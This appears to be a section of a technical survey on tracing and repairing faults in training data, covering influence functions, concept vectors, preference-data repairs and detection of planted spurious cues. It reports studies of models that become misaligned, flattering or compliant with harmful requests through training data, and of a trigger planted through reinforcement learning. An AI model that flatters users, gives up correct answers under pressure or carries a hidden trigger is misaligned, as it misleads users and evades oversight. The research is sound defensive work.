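In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a limit to filtering training data with persona vectors. For each of 12 recent news facts, they compared the effects of training a model on two datasets that stated the same falsehood. The answers in one came from a model instructed to assert the falsehood, and those in the other from a model given a story in which it was true. For 11 of the 12 facts, the instructed answers made the trained model more misaligned, meaning that it gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions. Persona vectors separated both datasets from true versions but gave the two about the same scores, so the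 scores didn't show which dataset would do more damage. The researchers also point out that such a filter can only detect traits that somebody chose to measure.

### Concept Influence

Influence functions estimate the effect of training more directly than persona vectors do. They approximate how a behaviour would change if one sample counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the sample's loss)

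Each gradient lists how fast a quantity changes with each of the model's weights. H describes the curvature of the loss as the weights change, and it takes a lot of computation to obtain for a large model.

This example omits H and uses a model with two weights. If the gradient of a sample's loss is (−2, 1), training on that sample moves the weights in the opposite direction, (2, −1). If the gradient of the behaviour is (3, 1), the behaviour grows by 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for each unit of training on the sample.

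Attribution methods usually measure a behaviour by the model's loss on one answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the strength of a concept vector, such as a persona vector for "evil". This is meant to stop the ranking of training samples from depending on incidental words. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned laws and identity checks. Ordinary influence functions picked out training samples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence picked out samples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) applies concept-level attribution to image generators.

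Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets, each half harmless and half faulty, with faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-ranked samples, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were. On every dataset, removing samples ranked by Concept Influence lowered the evil ratings more than removing samples ranked by ordinary influence functions.

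Concept Influence is no faster than ordinary influence functions. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 samples, compared with 1,161, and neither figure includes the time needed to prepare H. Kowal and colleagues show that the score used by Chen and colleagues, which took 142 seconds, is a rough approximation of Concept Influence. A simpler score, v · (activations for the training response), leaves out the model's own response and took 57 seconds. Both shortcuts worked well when the faulty samples resembled the test questions, but they were much less reliable on mathematics problems with wrong solutions, where the faster one sometimes failed completely.

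On a real dataset of conversations, however, the fastest shortcut did best. Fine-tuning on all the data raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of samples that the shortcut ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. This is useful, but the evil score was low from the start, so there was little harm to remove.

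### How far to trust a ranking

Other tests put the methods in a different order. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 samples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then removed the 6,000 samples it ranked highest.

| Ranking method | Share of the risky samples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
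| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe for the behaviour | 76% | 2.7% |
| Model judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge probably did best because risky financial advice is easy to recognise when reading it. More surprisingly, influence functions removed slightly more of the risky samples than the method based on activation changes, yet left twice as much misalignment. The remaining misalignment evidently depends on which risky samples a method removes as well as how many.

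*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a dataset that contained only bad career advice. A model trained on all of it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the samples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered it to about 40%, and removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. Filtering one model's data with another model's ranking generally had a smaller effect, so a list of harmful samples compiled for one model may be a poor guide for another.

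A ranking can also look accurate for the wrong reason. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a model to respond to a trigger with a nonsense word, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Gradient methods found the responsible part of the training more than four times as often as chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs, because the planted rewards had made the responsible steps' gradients larger. Without this control, comparing a ranking with the known answers would not have revealed the problem.

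### The snakes that remained

In an earlier test on images, removing the top-ranked samples changed nothing. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) asked which training images taught a network a concept. They trained ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, "snake" and a visual pattern in which fine detail gives way to a smooth area, such as fur against a plain wall.

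Konz and colleagues then used TRAK, a faster method related to influence functions that compresses the gradients, to score every training picture by its importance to the probe's predictions. For "snake", the top-scoring pictures looked relevant, showing whole snakes at late layers and similar textures at an early layer. But when the researchers removed the top 100, 1,000 or 10,000 pictures, retrained the networks and fitted new probes, the probes were as accurate as before. They conclude that support for a concept is spread over many examples.

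The test makes it easy for a concept to survive because Konz and colleagues removed pictures from the network's training set but not from the probe's, which still contained nearly 2,200 snakes. A network trained without any snake pictures could still pass if a probe could recognise snakes from features the network had learned from lizards, ropes and scaly textures. The test for the visual pattern was also small, with 20 pictures, so the accuracy could change only in steps of five percentage points.

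### Concentrated and diffuse causes

Konz and colleagues removed up to 7.8% of their training pictures, and Xiao and Aranguri removed 7.9% of their pairs. One likely reason for their opposite results is that Konz and colleagues tested whether a concept could still be read from the network, while Xiao and Aranguri tested what the model did.

A network retrained without the 200 watermarked kingfisher pictures might still represent lettering, because its training data also includes street signs and book covers, but it would no longer learn to connect the agency's watermark with kingfishers. A probe for lettering would then find no change, even though the fault was gone. For a confounded sample, a retraining test should therefore measure the link between the concept and the label rather than whether the network still represents the concept.

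The harmful compliance may be similar. A language model can probably both write a rude story and refuse to write one before DPO begins, and the preference pairs affect which it does. A minority of pairs can change that behaviour if few others affect it.

But a model can pick up an unwanted behaviour even when almost no training samples show it. Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3 7B, which gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. In the preference data, Dolci, the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and none of those shows the model wrongly giving in.

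Blank and colleagues traced the behaviour to the way Ai2 had made half of the pairs. In that half, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen responses, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 35%, and reversing all its labels lowered the rate to 0.6%. The responses apparently carry faint traces of the model that wrote them, which DPO adds up over many pairs.

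A test that used another method to select the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage giving in supports this explanation more convincingly than the failed removal does. Training on those pairs produced a rate less than three percentage points higher than training on 25,000 random pairs, and in one setup it was no higher. The failed removal is less convincing because about 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so removing 60,000 would leave enough to produce it even if the ranking were good.

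A behaviour can also be hard to remove because the model learned it earlier. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 samples and looked for the sources of habits such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-ranked 10% or 25% of samples generally worked no better than removing random ones, and most of the habits appeared even when the training data contained only programming problems. They favour the explanation that the model had already learned how an assistant talks, and that almost any assistant data brings this out. Their experiment was small, using about 1% of the full dataset, but *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a consistent result. Persona vectors taken from early in a model's first training, on general text, could still steer the finished model.

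The samples that taught such a trait may then be somewhere in that text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the sources of SAE features that control misaligned behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nautiyal notes that this establishes only a correlation, so the stories may not be the cause.

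Refusal was the exception in Rosser and Lee's experiments. Removing the top-ranked samples reduced it, and training on programming problems alone did not produce it, but adding the top-ranked samples to those problems did. Training on an unrelated part of the data is therefore a useful check before anyone spends money on ranking samples. If the behaviour still appears, removing a few thousand samples from the rest of the data probably won't get rid of it.

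## What should be done with the samples that are flagged?

The right response depends on why a sample was flagged. People should correct wrong labels and keep rare but valid samples. Confounded samples are harder, because deleting them also removes good examples of their class. It is often better to add the confounding cue to samples of other classes, or to leave the data alone and change the training or the model. These repairs work fairly well when a concept vector captures the cue cleanly, but they have worked much less well on some narrow behaviours that language models learn from preference data.

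### Relabel, keep or delete

| Flagged sample | Usual repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bee-eater labelled "kingfisher" | Correct the label | A false alarm becomes a new error |
| Kingfisher under water | Keep it and look for more like it | One picture may be too few to learn from |
| One of 100 near-copies of a laptop | Give each copy a weight of 0.01 | The copies may differ in ways that matter |
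| Watermarked kingfisher | Put the watermark on other classes, or change the training | The network turns to another cue |

Automatic relabelling is risky because it replaces a correct label whenever a flag is wrong. In the CIFAR-10 test of confident learning, about a third of the flagged pictures were correctly labelled. At that rate, relabelling 300 flagged pictures would fix at most about 200 labels and spoil about 100. Deleting them would lose about 100 good pictures, which hardly matters in a dataset of 50,000 but could matter a lot in a rare class.

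Xiao and Aranguri found that swapping the labels of flagged samples in preference data reduced harmful compliance by 78%, compared with 63% for removing the samples. However, a mistaken swap does more harm than a mistaken removal.

### The arithmetic of a watermark

In an example dataset of ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, 200 of the kingfisher pictures have a watermark and no other pictures do. A picture drawn at random has a 10% chance of showing a kingfisher.

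| Change to the data | Kingfisher pictures left | Chance that a watermarked picture shows a kingfisher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| Halve the weight of the 200 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Delete the 200 | 800 | No watermarked pictures left |
| Stamp 200 pictures from other classes | 1,000 | 50% |
| Stamp 200 pictures in each of the other nine classes | 1,000 | 10% |

Deleting the watermarked pictures breaks the link between the watermark and the kingfisher class, but it also removes a fifth of the class. Anders and colleagues warn that deletion also removes features the network could have learned from, which hurts most when data are scarce, and that retraining from scratch can take a lot of computation. Downweighting the pictures keeps them in the training set, and detecting the watermark then reduces the training loss by less. The link remains, however, because every picture with the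 watermark still shows a kingfisher.

Stamping a fifth of every class keeps all the pictures and makes the watermark uninformative, but only if the balance is right. If software stamps every picture with a probability of 20%, including the kingfishers, about 360 kingfishers and 1,800 other pictures will have the watermark. A watermarked picture then has a 17% chance of showing a kingfisher, so the watermark is still weakly linked to kingfishers.

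Anders and colleagues also mention the opposite repair, discarding all samples without the cue when most samples have it. This can't work for a watermark that appears only on kingfishers, because only kingfishers would be left.

Cues like the mannequin's head are hard to paste onto other pictures, and erasing a cue is often even harder. An opaque watermark, for example, hides the pixels beneath it. Some methods have a person mark the misleading region during training and then add copies of the picture with noise in that region. Others penalise the network when its attribution maps highlight the region. Anders and colleagues point out that this penalty doesn't guarantee that the network stops using the region, because researchers have made networks produce arbitrary attribution maps without changing their predictions.

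Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, mention a way to sort such corrections by whether they change the data, the loss, the gradients or the model. Concept vectors are useful when nobody can edit a cue cleanly in the picture, because they make it possible to add or remove the cue inside the network.

### Class artifact compensation

Anders and colleagues call their approach class artifact compensation, where an "artifact" is a confounding cue. It has two forms.

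The augmentative form further trains a finished network while adding the cue to random samples from every class. The cue can be a watermark blended into the pixels or a concept vector mixed into the activations at one layer. With a concept vector, that layer and all earlier ones stay fixed so that the vector keeps its meaning, and the later layers learn to ignore it.

The projective form needs no further training. It inserts a step after one layer that moves every picture to the same position along the concept vector:

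a′ = a − (v · a − v · z) v

Here a is the picture's activations, v is the concept vector with length 1, and z is the average activations of pictures without the cue. In the earlier watermark example, v was (0.6, 0.8) and the clean average was (2, 2), which scores 2.8. The picture with activations (3, 6) scores 6.6, so it has to move back by 3.8:

(3, 6) − 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.72, 2.96)

The new score is 2.8, the same as for every other picture, so the later layers can no longer use this direction. The augmentative form can use the same formula with the *watermarked* average as z, which adds the cue instead.

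The projection also changes clean pictures. A picture with no watermark and activations (3, 3) scores 4.2 and moves to (2.16, 1.88). Anders and colleagues assume that clean pictures hardly differ along v and that all other concepts lie at right angles to it. If "lettering" and "beak" overlap, removing one also removes part of the other.

How the vector is fitted also matters. Anders and colleagues use a linear classifier, which can give a poor direction for removal. In the earlier brightness example, the logo added (5, 0) to the activations, brightness added (5, 5), and the classifier's direction was (1, −1). Projecting out that direction leaves (2.5, 2.5) of the logo's effect, so the network would treat every picture with the logo as somewhat brighter. Projecting out the difference of averages removes the logo's effect completely, but it also removes half of the brightness signal.

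### Results on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues first tested the augmentative form on the networks they had trained with one digit partly coloured. They trained the networks further with that colour added to a fifth of the images in every class. All the networks then classified coloured digits almost as accurately as ordinary ones, at about 99%.

They then trained VGG-16 further on 100 ImageNet classes, adding one cue at a time to the pixels, and gave a comparison network the same training without the cue. When every validation picture carried the cue, compensation clearly helped for the Chinese characters from the "carton" class. For the puzzle-piece outlines, it raised accuracy from near collapse to about 50%. It helped slightly for the mannequin head and little or not at all for three small cues that had hardly affected the network. Accuracy on the original pictures did not visibly fall.

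Accuracy can fall slightly even when a repair succeeds. Suppose a network recognises 680 of 800 ordinary kingfisher photos and 190 of 200 watermarked ones, but would recognise only 170 of those 200 by the bird alone. A perfect repair, which stops the network from using the watermark, would lower its accuracy from 87% to 85% without making it any worse at recognising the birds themselves. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of how researchers detect and correct such cues, describes the usual remedy, which is to measure accuracy on data without the shortcut.

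The results looked better when Anders and colleagues instead added the cues as concept vectors. At the best layer for each of four cues, accuracy was almost as high with the cue as without it. But they used the same vector in training and testing, so this shows only that the network learned to ignore that vector. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the attribution maps suggest that the vector had not captured the cue, and the network still used parts of the pattern.

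The projective form has the same problem. With the mannequin vector added, projection raised the average score for the correct class from 0.48 to 0.87, close to its original level, but removing a direction that the experimenters have just added is almost guaranteed to restore the score. The coloured digits give better evidence because Anders and colleagues changed the pixels themselves. Projection improved average accuracy on these digits, though results varied a lot between classes, whereas projecting out random directions badly damaged the network.

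### Results on skin lesions and faces

On the ISIC 2019 skin pictures, adding the band-aid vector at a middle layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and projection restored it to 0.96. However, projection also raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.83 at the input layer, where the vector did not represent anything specific to moles. A good recovery therefore doesn't show that the method has removed the band-aid.

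The attribution maps are more informative. At a late layer, projection reduced the contribution of real band-aids and increased that of the moles beside them. At the middle layer, it sometimes reduced the mole's contribution as well. The moles in these pictures were harmless, so the more important test would be to put band-aids beside cancers and count how many cancers the corrected network misses.

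On Adience, the collection of faces, projection slightly lowered overall accuracy from its original 94%. The aim was to stop the network from treating shirt collars as a sign of a man. These are the changes at the late layer:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions that became right | 8.4% | 3.1% |
| Right predictions that became wrong | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Net change per 1,000 people, if 94% were right before | About 1 more right | About 7 fewer right |

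The correction was meant to treat women more fairly, but it apparently misclassified more of them. It may still have helped women with collars, whom the table doesn't show separately. More women may have been misclassified because Anders and colleagues fitted the vector using only pictures of men, so the formula moves women to the average position of men without collars. Projection probably also removed long hair as a cue for women, since the vector sometimes registered it as a collar.

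### When another cue takes over

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real datasets usually contain several shortcuts and that any set of edits covers only some of them. It describes a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in 2023, in which making a model rely less on one shortcut makes it rely more on another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, reports the same effect, citing Li et al.

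Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 kingfisher pictures show a river, but only 50 of the 200 watermarked ones do. Deleting the watermarked pictures raises the share with a river from 70% to 81%, which makes the river a more reliable cue. Adding the watermark to pictures of other classes leaves the share at 70%. But the watermark then no longer helps the network recognise kingfishers, and the network may learn to rely more on the river instead of the bird.

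In principle, edits that cover every shortcut would solve this. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that a model whose answers don't change under a complete set of such edits depends only on the features that belong to the label. In practice, someone has to repeat the search for shortcuts after each repair. The projective form is convenient for repeated repairs because it needs no extra training, but for the same reason it can only suppress a bad feature and can't make the network learn better ones.

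### Four ways to change what a language model learns

Bhalla and colleagues compare four ways to repair preference data. Three of them provide another explanation for an unwanted trait during training, so that DPO is less likely to build the trait into the model. The fourth removes the examples of the trait.

*Filtering* leaves out the preference pairs that show the trait, or just the tokens that show it. Leaving out tokens keeps the rest of the response, but it works only if the trait can be located in particular words.

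*Reward shaping* gives less credit for the trait. A probe or SAE feature measures how strongly each response shows it, and the loss takes the difference between the two responses into account:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ × (trait in chosen − trait in rejected))

Suppose the chosen response has links and the rejected one doesn't, so the difference is 1, and λ is 2. At the start of training the margin is 0. The push to favour the chosen response is 1 minus the output of σ, so it is 0.5 without the extra term and 0.12 with it. The model can still learn from pairs where both responses have links or neither does. If λ is −2, the push rises to 0.88, so the method can also strengthen a trait.

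*Steering during training* adds the trait's concept vector to the model's activations. This makes the trait likely already, so the weights need to change less to produce it. The developer stops adding the vector after training.

*Inoculation prompting* does something similar through the training prompt. The developer explicitly tells the model to show the trait, for example to use goblins as metaphors, and removes this instruction after training.

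### Goblins and formatting

To test the repairs on a known fault, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time: mentioning goblins, cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and avoiding a position on disputed questions. They rewrote the fine-tuning answers to about 5% of prompts. For about 5% of the prompts used in DPO, they created new preference pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. Although a small share of the training data mentioned goblins, about half of the model's answers to unrelated benchmark questions did.

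All four repairs reduced the planted traits, but token filtering was less reliable for diffuse traits such as formality, which runs through a whole response, than for the word "goblin", which is easy to leave out. Bhalla and colleagues did not test deleting the planted pairs, because that would amount to training on the original preference data.

The test favoured the repairs in one respect. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted responses and the examples that Bhalla and colleagues used to build the concept vectors. On separate prompts, these vectors distinguished responses with the trait from those without it almost perfectly. A developer who has just discovered an odd behaviour in a real dataset is unlikely to have a vector that separates responses so well.

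Formatting was a harder test because the faults came from Dolci itself. DPO on this dataset makes the model use more bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one of these at a time and counted all five by searching the answers for the relevant characters. Token filtering and reward shaping most consistently brought the rates back towards their pre-DPO levels, generally with little loss of benchmark accuracy.

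Targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, which is the opposite of the Whac-a-Mole effect. This is probably because a probe for bold type partly detects heavily formatted text in general. The side effect helps if a developer wants plainer answers, but not if they want to remove emojis and keep tables. Using SAE features affected the other kinds less, but it also reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because several features together represent bold type and the repair used only some of them.

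### Refusals, invented links and flattery

Reward shaping also restored refusals most consistently. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it generally increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO. It can strengthen refusals beyond what the model would learn from the data, while filtering can only stop the model from learning to comply. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of these results.

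Bhalla and colleagues first added the refusal vector while the model trained on chosen responses, many of which complied with harmful requests. This steering worked poorly, and the trained models responded less to the vector, perhaps because they had learned to counteract it. Adding the vector on the *rejected* responses worked better. Many of those were refusals, and the vector made them likely without changing the weights, so DPO trained the model less strongly against refusing.

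Goodfire attributes the improvement to training on a "debugged dataset". This is somewhat misleading, because the most consistent repair changes the loss rather than the dataset.

The repairs did much less for the four behaviours that appeared only with particular prompts. They reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for invented links, and the model still produced more of those than before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues report the best repair for each behaviour, so these results look better than a developer could expect from one method chosen in advance.

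They suggest that such behaviours are hard to separate from broader ones. A vector for flattery about physics may also contain politeness, enthusiasm and physics itself. Dolci also contains few examples of flattery outside physics, so a repair has few samples to act on. When they applied reward shaping to flattery in general, flattery fell to roughly its level before DPO but no further, and stronger shaping lowered benchmark accuracy.

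Bhalla and colleagues searched the preference data for text typical of the fish stories and removed the pairs that matched, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write such stories. The remaining pairs may have strengthened what the model had already learned from these stories during fine-tuning.

Goodfire plans to try rewriting individual samples next. For the invented links, a developer could add links to the rejected responses too, or remove them from both responses. Either change would stop links from predicting which response is preferred, much as stamping the watermark on every class stops it from predicting kingfishers. Removing the links seems safer, because a model that trains on more links may still learn to invent them.

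## Can these methods reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

These methods sometimes reveal faults that nobody suspects. SpRAy exposed the blue padding around aeroplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when checking by hand. Few people would have thought to look for the fish stories found in Dolci. But successes like these don't show how many faults stayed hidden. To measure that, experimenters have to plant a fault and see whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it. The best-known experiment of this kind had discouraging results, although it barely tested concept discovery.

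### A hospital tag that only the experimenters knew about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to judge a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognise ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class of the training pictures. To confirm that a network relied on the mark, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the marked class, and as clean if it did so for fewer than 10% with each of the three marks.

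They first tested attribution maps, comparing pairs of maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the hand X-rays, where the first three methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients) scored much alike:

| Maps compared | Tag, first three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, first three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
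|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on marked pictures, and the mark alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and clean networks, both on unmarked pictures | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and clean networks, both on marked pictures | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The first row shows that someone who looks at a tagged X-ray will usually see the tag highlighted. The blur hardly shows up, probably because it is a loss of detail across the whole background, with no object for the map to outline. But even a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network relies on the tag, because maps from clean networks, which ignored it, still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to a map of the tag alone.

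The second row represents a user who has only unmarked pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user to the tag. The results for guided backpropagation support this conclusion, but for the other three methods the similarity is weak by the paper's own scale, so the faulty network's maps look different from the clean network's. It would help to know how similar the maps of two clean networks are when training starts from different random weights. In practice, the user also has only one network, so they have nothing to compare its maps with.

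The second method, introduced by Kim and colleagues, measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses. For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were six regions, such as the wrist. When the experimenters added the tag or the stripes as a concept, the method revealed that the faulty network relied on it, but it did not reveal the blur even when that was added. When the planted mark was not included as a concept, the scores for the ordinary concepts did not differ significantly between faulty and clean networks. This is weak evidence if the test compared only six scores with six others, because it could then reach significance only if the two sets hardly overlapped. But the result is plausible, since a network can learn to use a tag and still respond to the wrist.

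The third method used influence functions to rank the training pictures, and when given a tagged X-ray, it ranked more tagged pictures near the top for a faulty network than for a clean one. Someone still has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the top pictures have in common. A common check on such rankings is the fraction of top pictures that belong to the same class as the test picture. This fraction was higher for the faulty networks than for the clean ones, so a user who relied on it would have trusted the faulty networks more.

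### A classifier that could tell

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain information about a fault even if people can't see it. For each planted mark, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a faulty network. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind for training and tested the classifier on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

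| Pictures and mark | Attribution maps | Training-point ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| dSprites, noise | 72% | 80% | 74% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 68% | 60% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 100% | 87% | 72% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 99% | 70% | 57% |

On 3dshapes, the attribution maps revealed the fault at least 98% of the time, even for unmarked pictures from classes unrelated to the mark. Cardozo and colleagues themselves could see no sign of the fault in these maps.

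Concept extraction, which estimates from the activations how strongly each concept is present, did worst in most of these tests, partly because it mainly helps when the picture contains the mark. An ideal version would always be right on marked pictures but would have to guess on unmarked ones, giving 75% accuracy with equal numbers of each. The real version was right on unmarked pictures 53% to 65% of the time.

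The classifier learned from 70 networks known to contain the mark it was meant to detect, an advantage that no user has. The fault was unknown only in that nobody had described it. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would be closer to the real problem. The reply shows that the information exists, but using it to find an unsuspected fault would take a method that needs no examples of that fault.

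### How far this applies to concept discovery

Both experiments mostly tested concepts that someone had specified in advance. The exception is a small test in which Adebayo and colleagues tried the first step of ACE, a discovery method that cuts pictures into pieces and then groups similar pieces. The cutting isolated the tag in only 25% of examples, and it did not work for stripes or blur. They take this as a bad sign, but 25% may be enough for a tag. If 1,000 X-rays have one, the 250 pieces showing it could form an obvious group. Singular value decomposition and sparse autoencoders don't cut up the picture, so a blur could in principle appear as one of their directions.

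Someone cleaning a training set also has an easier task than the user with only unmarked pictures, because the set includes the marked ones. But the experimenters appear to have marked every picture in the affected class, so a method that looks for groups within a class, such as SpRAy, might find no separate group. Comparing classes would be more likely to reveal the mark, since only one class has it.

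The evidence for discovery methods comes mainly from tests like those on coloured digits, where the separability score of Anders and colleagues missed some of the planted colours. Several known sources of error could also hide a fault or suggest one that isn't there.

### Names that depend on another dataset

To name what a network has learned, people often run it on a probe dataset, a second collection of pictures labelled with concepts such as "chair" or "dog". In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The explanation for the hockey arena class used grandstands, goals and ice rinks with one dataset,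 and playthings and roads with the other.

They also fitted concept vectors for 32 concepts to each dataset. The vectors separated pictures with and without the concept quite well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only 0.078, so they were nearly at right angles. The difference between the datasets is probably only part of the reason. With many activations, quite different directions can separate the same pictures, so two vectors fitted to separate halves of one dataset might not align well either.

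Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and methods that search the training data directly meet that condition. The risk is in naming the concepts. If a probe dataset has no label for watermarks, a watermark detector may get the name of the closest labelled concept, perhaps "signboard", and an auditor will overlook it.

Listed concepts can also be harder for a network to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. On a precision score adjusted for how common each item is, the typical concept reached 7.6% and the typical scene class 37.5%. An explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers and bathtubs, all harder to recognise than the bathroom itself. The network may well have relied on something easier that was not on the list, which is where an unsuspected fault would be.

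### Concepts that always come together

A confounder is by definition correlated with its class, and correlated concepts are hard to separate. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, examines this problem in concept bottleneck models. After they removed the bill from a picture of a bird, one model still made confident predictions about the bill.

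In a controlled test, the researchers generated pictures with two to four objects drawn from six shapes and made two of the shapes occur together, then tested the network on pictures where all shapes varied independently. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a rough ball made of triangles) always appeared together in training, the network recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1%. It had apparently learned to answer "icosphere" whenever it saw a torus. If the test pictures contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, that rule would be right 44% of the time.

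Accuracy for the icosphere stayed high until the correlation reached about 0.9, but with less training data it fell at lower correlations. A correlation can also lower accuracy for a shape that isn't part of it. When cubes always came with cones, the network failed to learn cubes, and its accuracy for cylinders fell to 81% even though cylinders varied independently.

In the dataset of 100 species, watermarks on 200 of the 1,000 kingfisher pictures give a correlation of about 0.45 between watermark and species, and watermarks on 900 would give about 0.95. If the limit for these shapes is a rough guide for confounders too, a network could learn watermark and species separately in the first case but might confuse them in the second. The most reliable confounders, which are the most useful to a network for predicting the label, would then also be the hardest to find as separate concepts. The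 rounded corners that always came with a blue stole in ImageNet are an extreme case.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the confusion, because the test pictures usually have the same correlation. Heidemann and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy on pictures that contain only one of the two concepts with accuracy on the rest. They also gave the pictures with only one concept more weight in training, which raised accuracy for the icosphere from 72% to 81% at a correlation of 0.94. Both steps need some pictures that contain one concept without the other, and someone has to know which two concepts to compare.

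### Features that miss their own concept

SAE features have a related weakness. People usually name a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see how many similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*) measured this by giving a language model 15 texts that activated a feature and asking for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

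They tested an autoencoder with about a million features. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor generated texts did not cause these low scores. In a blind check, people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

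One known cause is absorption, in which a "mathematics" feature may stay inactive on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature already covers it. Larger dictionaries have more of these narrow features, and their average sensitivity was lower, at 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000.

If 200 preference pairs contain invented links and the "link" feature has a sensitivity of 0.86, it will detect about 172 of them. That is enough to notice the problem, but a cleanup would leave 28 pairs in the data. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the feature would detect 40. These sensitivity figures may be too high for rare faults, because Tian and colleagues left out features for which they could not collect 15 examples in two million tokens.

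### Features that change from one run to the next

Retraining an autoencoder can also produce a different dictionary. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, recount earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. In their own experiments, they varied the amount of data and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding directions of the same reference feature.

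| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK autoencoder | Recovered, standard ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

All of these autoencoders reproduced the activations nearly as well as the reference did. This is possible because different features can add up to the same activations, as in the earlier example of a picture that could be described as either "watermark and water" or "beak and water". A dictionary without a watermark feature can therefore reproduce a watermarked picture's activations perfectly, and an auditor who reads its features will learn nothing about the watermark.

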